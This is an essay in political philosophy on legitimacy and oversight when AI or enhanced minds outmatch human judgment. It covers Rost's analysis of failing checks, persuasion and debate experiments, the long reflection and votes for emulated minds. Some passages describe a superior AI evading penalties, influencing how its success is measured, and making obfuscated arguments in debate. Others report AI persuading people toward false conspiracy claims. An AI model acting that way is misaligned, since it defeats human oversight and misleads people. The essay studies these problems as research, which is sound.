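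Letting citizens hold someone responsible for a system's effects is probably the best available answer to Danaher for the systems that governments use now. It would not give citizens the grasp of the system's inner workings that he wants, and it works only if they can see the effects and judge them for themselves.

### Central banks and checks that fail together

Rost finds that very different theories of government assume cognitive comparability, meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. John Rawls held that power over citizens is legitimate only if all reasonable citizens could endorse its basic terms, which requires them to understand the justification. Pettit's theory requires that citizens can tell when the government is interfering with them arbitrarily. Even Raz, whose service conception lets people obey an authority without following its reasoning, requires that they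 can judge how well it has served them.

To see what happens without this assumption, Rost imagines giving a limited constitutional role to an AI system far more capable than any human institution. The system might check whether countries are keeping a treaty, or watch for threats to human survival. Human governments keep all their other powers, must periodically renew the system's mandate, and may suspend or dissolve the system. Rost also supposes that the system sincerely tries to do its job. He then asks whether the arrangement would be legitimate, accountable and open to correction, whether it would leave people free from domination, whether the system's powers would stay limited, and whether government could survive the system's failure.

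Central banks are his main example of successful supervision by people who know less. Most legislators understand far less about interest rates than central bankers do. But the bank publishes its minutes, its governor has to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can replace the governor when the term ends. Legislators can also check, with help from staff economists, whether the bank is meeting its inflation target. If one check is weak, the others may still work. For example, a bank with obscure minutes may have a governor who answers questions clearly.

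With Rost's AI system, legislators could not understand the minutes or tell a good answer from a bad one, and they would have little idea when the system deserved to lose its mandate. The system might also be able to evade any penalty. These checks would fail together because they all depend on the legislators' ability to judge the system.

Suppose three checks each miss a serious mistake one time in five. If they fail independently, all three miss the same mistake only one time in 125. If they all fail for the same reason, all three miss it one time in five, and the second and third checks add nothing.

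Rost probably overstates how independent the checks on existing institutions are. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that even with ordinary algorithms, penalties depend heavily on information and explanations, because people who do not understand a decision cannot challenge it or report a fault. Central banks have the same weakness to some extent. A legislature that learned nothing from the minutes or the testimony would have trouble knowing when to replace the governor. It can still supervise the bank mainly because shoppers notice inflation without the bank's help.

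The important question is therefore whether people would have evidence of a superior system's results that did not come from the system. Rost gives two reasons to doubt that they would. The system would change the world so much that nobody could easily tell what would have happened without it. It could also predict how people would measure its success and influence the measurements.

Suppose the system reported that it had prevented twelve pandemics. People would have seen no pandemic either way, so they could not tell whether it had saved millions of lives or raised twelve false alarms. They might look at how many people were dying of infectious disease, but they would also need to know how many would have died otherwise. Perhaps only the system could estimate that number well, or determine whether the death rate was the right thing to measure.

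Rost considers the objection that his conclusion was inevitable because he applied democratic standards to a system he had defined as beyond human comprehension. He replies that not everything fails his standards. Central banks do fairly well on accountability, for example, and sentencing software does badly on legitimacy. This shows that the standards can distinguish between existing institutions, but not that they are the right ones for a superior mind. More convincingly, he also replies that some of the failures may be faults in the theories rather than in the AI system, and he wants to know which ones.

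### What better institutions could repair

According to Rost, some of the failures depend on current technology. Better tools for reading AI systems could make those systems more accountable, and researchers might find designs that reliably accept correction. Rost is not very confident about either. Checks that share a weakness may keep failing together even if each one improves. A system that lets people shut it down must want to let them, be unable to stop them, or be less capable than Rost assumed.

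Better institutions might solve two other problems, the growth of the system's powers and overreliance on it. Its powers could grow because legislatures, impressed by its work, kept giving it more to do. They could also grow in an emergency, if only the system could act in time and people approved of its action afterwards, or if the system found that its task was connected with almost everything else.

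Formal limits can be weak even when the gap in ability is small. National parliaments in the European Union may object that a proposed law should be left to the member states. If a third of their votes support the objection, the European Commission has to review the proposal but need not withdraw it. The parliaments first reached this threshold in 2012, over a proposal about strikes and other collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the member governments did not support it. Rost thinks a superior system would need stricter limits, enforced by an independent body. He also suggests using several systems that check one another, to avoid depending on a single one.

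Rost thinks his remaining problems, legitimacy and domination, would require new theory. Nobody has worked out what could justify power to people who cannot understand the justification, or how people could control a ruler that is permanently and vastly more capable than they are. Pettit holds that even a perfectly kind ruler dominates people if it could interfere with them whenever it liked. The usual remedy is to change the institution or replace the officials, but neither would help if the domination came from the difference in ability.

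The boundary between these problems is less clear than Rost's classification suggests. Having several AI systems would protect people only if people could tell whether the systems were checking one another or cooperating. A court that enforced the limits would have to recognize when a system had exceeded them. Both remedies depend on the human judgment whose failure caused the difficulty.

People might also keep some control without understanding much. A train passenger who cannot drive can still pull the emergency brake. If humans could still shut a system down, they would not need to follow its reasoning, though they would need some sign that something was wrong. Rost's suggestion that such systems should work only where people can judge the results fits this well. Under that rule, an AI system might run the power grid, since everyone notices a blackout, but it could not decide on AI succession.

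### AI rule and the achievements of a people

Suppose all these difficulties disappeared, and everyone knew that an AI ruler would decide better than humans. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to it.

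Several objections to Mill's proposal to give graduates extra votes seem weaker against AI rule. Extra votes for graduates rank some citizens above others, while under AI rule all citizens would be equally powerless. Graduates may share the prejudices of their class, but an AI does not belong to a class. Aristotle's argument that the wise decide better when they consult other people fails because Donahue's AI, by definition, outperforms any group of humans.

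The objections still apply in part. The companies that train an AI could give it biases as hard to detect as the latent features that worry Estlund. The subjects of an absolute monarch are also equal to one another, but Viehoff would hardly say that they live on equal terms with the monarch. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, argues that epistocrats cannot identify who is politically competent even among ordinary voters, and defining an AI as more likely to be correct does not help anyone identify such an AI.

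Donahue's own objection would hold even if people had found one. He argues that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as distinct from its individual members, enough opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. He calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection.

The abolition of the British slave trade may be such an achievement. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions against the trade, and Parliament abolished it in 1807 after a long campaign. Britain was responsible for abolition, as it was for the trade itself. An AI ruler might have ended the trade on its first day in power, but the British would then have had no part in ending it.

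The same example shows the danger of giving this kind of achievement too much weight. The people on the slave ships would have been far better off under the AI, and it would be monstrous to prolong an injustice so that a nation could take credit for ending it. Donahue's objection need not justify such a delay, since it requires only adequate opportunity for this kind of achievement. A people might let an AI settle urgent questions of justice and keep enough other decisions for itself.

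Donahue's objection is also hard to classify. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates instrumental reasons for preferring democracy, which concern its consequences, from non-instrumental ones. Donahue's objection does not depend on democracies making better decisions, but it does seem to value democracy partly because it makes collective achievement possible. If collective achievement is a good consequence like any other, an AI ruler that decided correctly would take it into account and leave some decisions to humans. Their achievements could still be real, as a child's are when her parents let her climb a tree by herself, but the AI would choose which decisions humans could make.

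Suppose voters approve AI succession on the enhanced panel's advice, and the panel is right. Whether the voters have achieved anything depends on what they contributed. If they only copied the panel's answer, they did not work out what should become of humanity, just as a student who copies a correct proof has not proved the theorem.

People can achieve something together by acting on advice whose reasoning they cannot follow. Most of those who helped eradicate smallpox knew little virology, but they knew what the disease did to people and wanted to be rid of it, and many spent years tracing cases and vaccinating whole villages. The achievement was theirs because they did the work and understood its purpose, even though they left the biology to others.

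The voters would deserve much less credit. The panel would have found the answer, the AI systems would do whatever came next, and the voters would understand the purpose only from a summary. They would deserve some credit for trusting the right people if they had carefully investigated the panel's interests and methods. They might also deserve credit for giving up power, as a king does if he abdicates for the good of his country, although the king knows why his country will be better off without him. If the voters would have voted no just as readily on the panel's advice, they deserve almost no credit for the result.

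Citizens who followed advice on tax policy that they did not understand could still do something admirable together the next year. After a vote for AI succession, anything humans achieved together would depend on what the AI systems allowed. A vote against it would not be much of an achievement either, especially if confusion was the only reason for it, but people could keep trying to understand the question.

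## Experiments with human judges and stronger arguers

Voters who only copied the enhanced panel's answer would deserve little credit for it. Whether they could do better depends on how well people judge arguments from someone who knows more or reasons better. Nobody can test this with enhanced people yet, but researchers have tested it with AI systems. Some measured how much an AI can change people's opinions, and others measured whether the AI brought people closer to the right answer.

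### How far AI can change opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 15 minutes with a human or an AI who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

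The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, had paid time to research them and earned more if they persuaded more. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversations did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did. AI also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with at most 34 percent for any group of human persuaders.

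Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive. The AI lost its whole advantage over them when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. Normally it answered within a second and wrote about 294 words each time, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage therefore seems to have come from how much information it supplied rather than from deeper reasoning. A fast emulated mind might have the same advantage even if it reasoned no better than an ordinary person.

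In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that formerly raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a control conversation, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on their policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This is reassuring about ordinary politics, where people can vote again after they change their minds, but in the referendum on AI succession, voters would need to stay persuaded only until polling day.

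People may also meet less persuasion in daily life than in experiments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of those then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation shifted it by 21. The researchers conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force anyone into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no evidence that AI is as persuasive outside experiments as it is in them. But many voters in the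 referendum would probably ask for the open conversation, because they would want the panel's argument explained.

Neither experiment on policy opinions measured whether people moved toward the truth, because the proposals had no agreed right answer. Hackenburg and colleagues did check the persuaders' factual claims. They found that listeners were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had made things up when more of the claims were false.

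### Whether people move toward the truth

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion about conspiracy theories, a subject on which they could say which side was right. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a model without its usual safeguards, belief fell by 12.1 points out of 100 when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favor. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. Participants thought the AI that promoted conspiracy theories gave more new information and better arguments than the one that argued against them.

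When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate claims, its arguments for the theories raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against them worked almost as well as before. Correcting the AI's false claims in a second conversation also brought belief below its starting level. Both remedies require a reliable source on which claims are true, and voters might have no such source on AI succession except the panel.

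*Just the Facts* (2026) helps explain why false arguments can work so well. An AI that only supplied facts and counterarguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as one that set out to persuade. An AI that tried to persuade without evidence did much worse. People seem to respond more to evidence than to rhetoric, but this serves them well only if they can tell real evidence from invented evidence.

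Experience can teach people whom to trust, but only if they find out who was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people questions about science, logic and probability, then let them discuss five of the questions with an AI. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. They followed the AI 67 percent of the time if it had always been right and 21 percent of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded people 48 percent of the time, and the one that was always right did no better, at 38 percent. People without feedback could not have followed Goldman's advice to check an expert's track record.

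A government could adapt the conspiracy experiment to test how much a referendum on AI succession would mean. Before the vote, panel members would argue for succession to some randomly chosen citizens and against it to others. If the two groups moved equally far in opposite directions, the result would mostly reflect which side the panel had taken, and the referendum would be a formality even if every voter had listened carefully and felt convinced.

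### One adviser or two

The people in these experiments heard only one side. In 2018 the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that humans could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two such systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so honest debaters would usually win.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 19 people, mostly student debaters, took turns in the different roles. The debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge had not, and could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges answered 84 percent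 of questions correctly after a debate and 74 percent after talking to one adviser.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the debaters with AI models. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with one adviser and 60 percent without help. In further tests with AI judges, as the arguers became more persuasive, judges became more accurate with two debaters and less accurate with one adviser. A more persuasive adviser also defends wrong answers better, and nobody points out the mistakes.

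Later studies used questions about the real world and found smaller gains. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted mainstream views about Covid-19 and half of whom doubted them. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while a single adviser barely changed it, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. But when people with mainstream views started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they ended with the right answer in only 39.5 percent of sessions.

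Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people in several versions of an experiment about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters had no hidden text to consult, so their advantage lay in their general knowledge and ability. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, only a little above the 50 percent expected from guessing, while a single adviser did not raise it. Groups reached 65.3 percent when members voted separately and confident members' votes counted for more, but discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy.

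These comparisons may overstate the benefit of debate, because the single adviser is wrong half the time and a real adviser would usually be more reliable. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people a model that was right on 75 percent of the questions, and told them that it was right most of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both answers, which helped them when the model was wrong but did not make them more accurate overall. In another experiment, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. Someone who always accepted that model's answer would have been right 75 percent of the time, and many people who tried to judge for themselves would do worse. The better the panel's usual record, the harder it would be for voters to improve on deferring to it, and the less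 likely they would be to notice a rare mistake.

The referendum as planned resembles consultancy because the panel presents only one side. The government could improve it by ordering half the panel to make the best possible case against AI succession, whatever those members believed, just as the debaters in the experiments argued for sides they had not chosen.

### Right answers without understanding

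Judges in these studies succeeded if they chose the right one of two answers, which they could do without understanding much. A judge might side against a debater who kept avoiding a question and still know very little about the story. She could also follow every sentence of an argument and be wrong, because nobody had shown her the passage that contradicted it. Errors of this kind were common in Michael and colleagues' debates, where the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46 percent of the judges' mistakes.

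Showing the judge the passage later can correct that error. If she had been unable to understand the argument, more evidence might not help, and she might not know she had misunderstood.

On an instrumental account of legitimacy, accuracy might be enough, although voters who watched the same debate would tend to make the same mistakes. Lafont would still object that a voter who chose a side because it seemed honest could not justify the decision to anyone else.

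### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate also fails if the honest side cannot show the judge what is wrong with the other side's argument. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes misleading arguments that sound plausible and take a long time to refute. A dishonest debater can keep making them until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder problem, the obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can find. In one common design, a debater defends a claim by dividing it into smaller claims, and the opponent picks one to attack. They repeat this until the dispute is small enough for a human to settle. A dishonest debater might divide a false claim into a thousand smaller ones that all look true. The opponent may know that at least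 one is false, because the conclusion is false, but she will probably pick a true one and lose. Debaters in earlier experiments found this tactic by themselves.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the opponent estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, instead of finding the false one. The first debater must then show that a particular estimate is wrong. If neither debater can locate the flaw, the first debater cannot do this, and the opponent wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest opponent can defeat a dishonest debater this way, on average, with roughly as much computation as the dishonest debater uses.

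The drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. If an argument has a hundred independent steps and the opponent gives each a 99 percent chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 37 percent chance of being true by those estimates, even if every step is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise success only for arguments that remain probable despite small doubts about their parts.

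That would be a serious handicap in most research, but it seems right for an irreversible decision. If small doubts could undermine the panel's case for AI succession, the case would fail, and humans would stay in charge while the panel looked for a more robust one. The panel has already warned that shortening its argument loses the decisive considerations, so the argument may well be this fragile.

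### What a computer-checked proof certifies

Mathematicians can sometimes rely on an argument they cannot follow, even if they don't trust the person or AI that wrote it. The author writes out every step in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. The core of the program can be small enough for specialists to inspect.

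The mathematician Thomas Hales turned to proof checkers after he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. The conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74 percent of space, the share that oranges fill in a grocer's pyramid. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees said they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not check all the calculations. Hales and his colleagues wrote out the whole proof in formal language, and in 2014 they finished a version that proof checkers accepted.

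The checker verifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people must still judge whether the statement matches what mathematicians meant. To do so, they have to read the definitions of an arrangement of spheres and of the share of space it fills. If a mistake in the first definition meant that nothing counted as an arrangement, then "no arrangement fills more than 74 percent of space" would be true whatever the percentage, and the checker would accept it. Reading the definitions takes expertise, but far less work than following the whole proof.

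A moral argument could also have a certificate, but it would be less useful because people would still dispute the premises. Suppose someone argues that we should bring about whichever future contains the most happiness, that a future run by AI systems would contain the most, and that we should therefore hand control to them. A checker would immediately approve this argument, but few people who reject the conclusion would change their minds.

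The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations of different sizes and levels of well-being can satisfy a short list of conditions that most people find hard to deny. A checker could confirm the proof, but people would still have to decide which condition to give up.

Even so, a certificate could help voters. If the panel could reduce its case to ten premises and a checked proof, the public could argue about the premises without following the thousands of steps in the proof. But people don't agree on a definition of well-being the way mathematicians agree on the definition of a sphere, and a definition that looked harmless might already assume most of the conclusion. And if some premises used concepts that only enhanced people could grasp, the public still couldn't evaluate the case, because the part they couldn't understand would now be in the premises.

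### Larger gaps and questions of value

The judges who did best in the debate experiments lacked only access to a short story that they could have read in about an hour. This is a case of opacity, which well-chosen quotations can greatly reduce. Carro and colleagues' judges faced a gap in ability as well as knowledge, and debate left them much less accurate. However, the studies differ in too many other ways to show that the type of gap was the reason.

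The effect of a wider gap is uncertain. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study of four games in which a weaker system supervised a stronger one. For a given difference in ability, debate worked best, but every method worked less often as the stronger system improved. However, in Khan and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, so a much better reasoner might also be much better at exposing a rival's mistakes. None of these experiments tested a gap nearly as wide as the one between the panel and the public.

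People might try to bridge a large gap in ability with a series of AI judges, each slightly more capable than the last. Carro and colleagues' results give this idea little support. With AI judges that were given no prior beliefs, debate raised one model's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but another's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

No experiment has tested whether stronger arguers move people's views toward the truth about what is worth having, because nobody has undisputed answers to such questions. Researchers need to know the right answers to score the judges in a debate experiment, so they can use only questions that some human has already answered. The persuasion experiments include policy disputes that depend partly on values, but they can measure only how far people's views move.

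Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem has this problem too, because it treats human judgment as correct on the smallest questions. That is reasonable if people should have the final say about what is worth having. But the panel may argue that human judgment is mistaken on those questions, and a debate that humans score could not settle whether the panel is right.

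## A long reflection led by enhanced or emulated people

Because people may be mistaken about what is worth having, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose a long reflection, in which all of humanity would try to improve its judgment before deciding anything permanent. But some participants might think much faster than others or exist in thousands of copies, and they could come to control the outcome even if everyone else kept a voice and a vote.

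### What Ord and MacAskill propose

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) divides humanity's future into three phases. In the first, people reduce the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a very low level. In the second, the long reflection, they work out what kind of future would be best, and in the third they create it. Ord guesses that it would be worth spending centuries or more on the long reflection before making major irreversible changes. He hopes it would reach a final answer. This might be the true answer, if moral questions have true answers, or otherwise the one people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If they could not converge, they would look for the future that best reconciled the remaining views, perhaps by dividing up the galaxies.

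MacAskill has imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, all far more intelligent and scientifically knowledgeable than people today. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he adds that societies should differ from one another and let people move fairly freely between them, since migration is some evidence of which societies are better. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, prevent any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, and postpone settling the stars for many centuries.

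In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 interview by 80,000 Hours, Ord says he is describing what humanity would do if it could act as a single agent. He accepts that a real discussion might turn into a political fight. He wants conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a settlement that reflects who has power now.

*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post that quotes Ord's definition, asks who belongs to the "we" who reflect. Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, but most people alive then took no part in it. A long reflection could also leave out people who are less inclined to reflect, especially if the participants came to think that anyone who still disagreed had not thought hard enough.

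### Hanson's criticism and a dilemma about enhancement

The economist Robin Hanson (2021) rejects the whole idea in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. He argues that many small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that people could reverse only with great difficulty. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require a world government far more intrusive than one that only guarded against nuclear war or pandemics. He also expects that people would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and that many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt, and the reflection might last forever.

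Dai (2026) argues in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that time to think will not be enough, because people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, overestimate their own competence, care a great deal about status and fall for plausible-sounding arguments. Dai wants humanity to correct these flaws before it builds extremely powerful technologies. Ord replied in 2026 that he regards this as part of the same project. He pictures the reflection taking place before anyone builds superintelligent AI, ideally over thousands of years and without a formal structure. People would postpone only radical technologies and choices, and could adopt each one when they judged its risk to be low. Ord also answered Hanson in this discussion. He thinks Hanson attacks a straw man, because neither Ord nor MacAskill proposed stopping all change.

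The reply meets much of Hanson's objection, but somebody would still have to enforce the postponements worldwide and decide which technologies count as radical, as human enhancement probably does. *Long reflection*, an Effective Altruism Forum page, reports the criticism that people could not eliminate existential risk without first making irreversible decisions that the reflection was supposed to settle, including some about cognitive enhancement.

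Humanity would therefore have to choose between reflecting with ordinary minds, which might take thousands of years, and enhancing the participants first, which would settle one of the largest questions before the reflection began. The recent essay *For A Deep Reflection* favors a faster process, suggesting that AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. It also suggests that humanity should wait for a better decision-maker than today's humans before reshaping the universe.

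### A million years of argument in one year

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think thousands, and perhaps millions, of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. Suppose a company emulates one philosopher, makes a thousand copies of her and runs each copy at a thousand times human speed. Each copy lives through a thousand years in one calendar year, so together they produce a million person-years of argument. Ten thousand unenhanced philosophers would produce a hundredth as much in the same year.

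If the copies published only one book for every hundred person-years of work, they would still publish 10,000 books that year. Someone who read one a week would need about 192 years to finish them, and another 10,000 would appear the following year.

The copies' speed would probably matter more than their number. A thousand people working in parallel for a year cannot make the progress that successive generations make in a thousand years, because later ideas build on earlier ones. After one calendar year, the copies' views could differ from ours as much as ours differ from those people held a thousand years ago, even if the copies were no cleverer than the original philosopher.

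But they would learn less from a million person-years of one mind's argument than one might expect, because all the copies start with the same prejudices and gaps in knowledge. One commenter on Dai's post attributes moral progress to a network of people who have different blind spots and correct one another's errors, and warns that a few hugely prolific AI systems could come to dominate that network.

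The copies would also run short of evidence. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay criticizing MacAskill's version, argues that war, trade and engineering reward people who understand the world. Without such pressures, ideas may succeed because they are fun to believe or because people are punished for doubting them. The danger would be greater for people who could argue for centuries between one observation and the next. To see how a new kind of society treated the generation that grew up in it, they would have to wait 25 calendar years, which they would experience as 25,000 years.

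### How participation could become a formality

Wikler's enhanced majority restricts other people's liberties, but the copies would not need to. Suppose a world assembly of ordinary and emulated delegates meets once a month to guide the reflection, and the public votes at the end. Each copy has about 83 subjective years to prepare between meetings.

The copies would arrive at every meeting with the options and the timetable already drafted, and the other delegates would often have nothing better to propose. The order of the votes can also decide the result. Suppose a third of the public ranks human rule first, shared rule second and AI rule last. Another third ranks shared rule first, AI rule second and human rule last, and the remaining third ranks AI rule first, human rule second and shared rule last. A different two-thirds majority then prefers human rule to shared rule, shared rule to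 AI rule, and AI rule to human rule. If people vote by these rankings, first between two options and then between the winner and the third, the third option always wins.

If the public first chooses between human rule and shared rule, human rule wins and then loses to AI rule. If it first chooses between shared rule and AI rule, shared rule wins and then loses to human rule. Whoever sets the order therefore picks the winner, even though everyone votes freely and honestly. The assembly could choose the order by lot, but this would not help if the copies had also written the options.

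Criticism might become pointless too. Suppose an unenhanced philosopher publishes an objection. An hour later, the copies have had 114 person-years to work on a reply, and almost everyone who reads the objection will find the reply beside it. A correct reply would help readers, but they may be unable to tell whether it is correct. The critic might need months to write a rejoinder, which the copies would also answer within an hour. Many people would stop trying. As *Reading List Preview* observes, people who expect others to decide have less reason to look into a question for themselves.

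The assembly could slow the copies down, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their AI persuaders, by limiting the length of each reply and delaying it for a month. This would give readers time to consider an objection on its own, but it would also give the copies another 83 years of their own time to refine their answer.

Emulated people need only speed and the ability to copy themselves to set the agenda and reply quickly. An ordinary reader could still follow any one of the copies' arguments, though she might not have time to find the one that mattered. It would be a deeper problem if the copies changed the question. After several centuries of debate, they might decide that "Should AI succeed humanity?" is confused and replace it with a question whose terms take a lifetime to learn. If they had also enhanced themselves, ordinary people might be unable to learn the terms at all.

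The copies might be right to replace the original question, since a long reflection would have little value if it could never revise its questions. But the public could then vote only on a translation of the new question, which the copies would have to supply. Ordinary people could instead insist on voting on the original question, which they would understand even though it might be confused.

The informal process Ord prefers would make all this easier for the copies. He points out that philosophy has made progress for three thousand years without a formal structure, and he fears that formal rules could trap the reflection in a mistake. But during that time everyone thought at roughly the same speed, so no school could publish more than its rivals could read. If some people thought much faster than others, whoever could write the most would dominate an informal debate.

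### Votes for minds that can be copied

The copies could do all of this without any extra votes. If each copy also had a vote, they could win elections. An emulated person who doubled her numbers 25 times would have more than 33 million copies, enough to outvote a country of 30 million. Shulman and Bostrom note that ordinary democratic principles would entitle such a majority to political control, including over welfare payments and property rights. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either modify the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

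Bostrom and Shulman test a new rule by asking whether people would accept it for humans who had the same powers. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit reproduction. If humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably stop rich candidates from winning with "voting-clones", for instance by making a person share her vote with her copies. Similar rules for emulated people would therefore not single them out unfairly. Bostrom and Shulman also think that two minds with equal moral status may have unequal political power. For example, a state might give less power to illegally mass-produced copies so that nobody would gain by making them.

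*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues that this approach is too conservative because it proceeds as if the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could be adapted to minds that do not fit the Declaration's assumptions. Voting does assume that minds are separate and countable. Emulated people would fit this assumption better than most digital minds, at least at first.

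One vote per mind would treat everyone who must obey the law alike, but it would let whoever owned the most hardware create the most voters. A country could keep the rule and restrict copying. A commenter in *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among emulated minds, objects that this would be a huge artificial limit on something many people would want to do, and that the alternative is a huge majority of copies without votes.

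A country could also fix the number of votes before copying begins. The philosopher would keep her one vote, and each of her thousand copies would cast a thousandth of it, so nobody could win an election by copying herself. But the copies would have separate interests, since a court could imprison one, or a company could delete it, without affecting the others. Each copy would also experience a government's four-year term as 4,000 years. It is hard to justify giving someone so exposed to the state's power a thousandth of her neighbor's vote. The rule would also have to cover new digital minds that are not copies of anyone. Giving them full votes would let people evade the rule by creating new minds instead of copies, but giving them none would create a permanent class without a say in government.

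Fixing the copies' number of votes would not limit their influence on the debate either. Even if they shared one vote, they could still produce their million person-years of argument and persuade everyone else.

A separate chamber for the unenhanced, with a veto over irreversible steps, would protect them however many minds joined the other side. Its members could refuse without following an argument, so a gap in reasoning would weaken a veto less than it weakens an equal vote. But Hanson's worry about a small group that blocks change forever applies here. If only one person in a thousand remained unenhanced, the chamber could deny the other 999 a future they all wanted. The fastest minds would suffer most from the delay, since they would experience ten calendar years as 10,000, although they could shorten the wait by running more slowly.

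For AI succession, a veto still seems better than the two voting rules, because a refusal leaves the question open. The veto would be much harder to defend if the chamber also used it to deny emulated people protection from abuse. The chamber's members might be talked into consenting, and they would need some way to enforce a refusal.

Bostrom and Shulman discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that two parties who distrust each other could build to enforce an agreement. If both sides design the system, the weaker one may miss a flaw that the stronger one hid in it. The weaker side could instead design the system alone and let the stronger side inspect it, but might lack the skill to make it work. In a long reflection led by enhanced or emulated people, unenhanced citizens would be the weaker side.

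### Whether the conclusion would be humanity's own

Suppose the assembly adopts fair rules, and after twenty years its enhanced and emulated members agree that AI should succeed humanity. People could reasonably disagree about whether humanity had reached this conclusion or another group had reached it on humanity's behalf.

Ord wants the answer that people would converge on under ideal reflection, and the enhanced members may be closer to those conditions than anyone before them. Most people would like to know more, reason better and be less prejudiced. If the enhanced members began as ordinary people and changed only in ways that ordinary people would welcome, their judgment might be the best available guide to what humanity would think under ideal reflection. Dai's list of human flaws supports this view, because if people today are easy to manipulate and preoccupied with status, it is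 not obvious that their present opinions should count as humanity's considered view.

But courts do not let people judge their own cases, however clever or honest they are. The emulated members would be deciding whether minds more like theirs should direct the future, and they might expect to share in the power. As with the panel, enhancement might also have changed their values. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people may change their own motives without foreseeing the drawbacks, and then be unwilling to change back because of their new motives. If so, the members' satisfaction with what they had become would be poor evidence that others should want the same. Ord says that transforming humanity might make the future even better, but that nobody should feel forced into it. Transformed people leading the reflection would be judging an option they had already taken.

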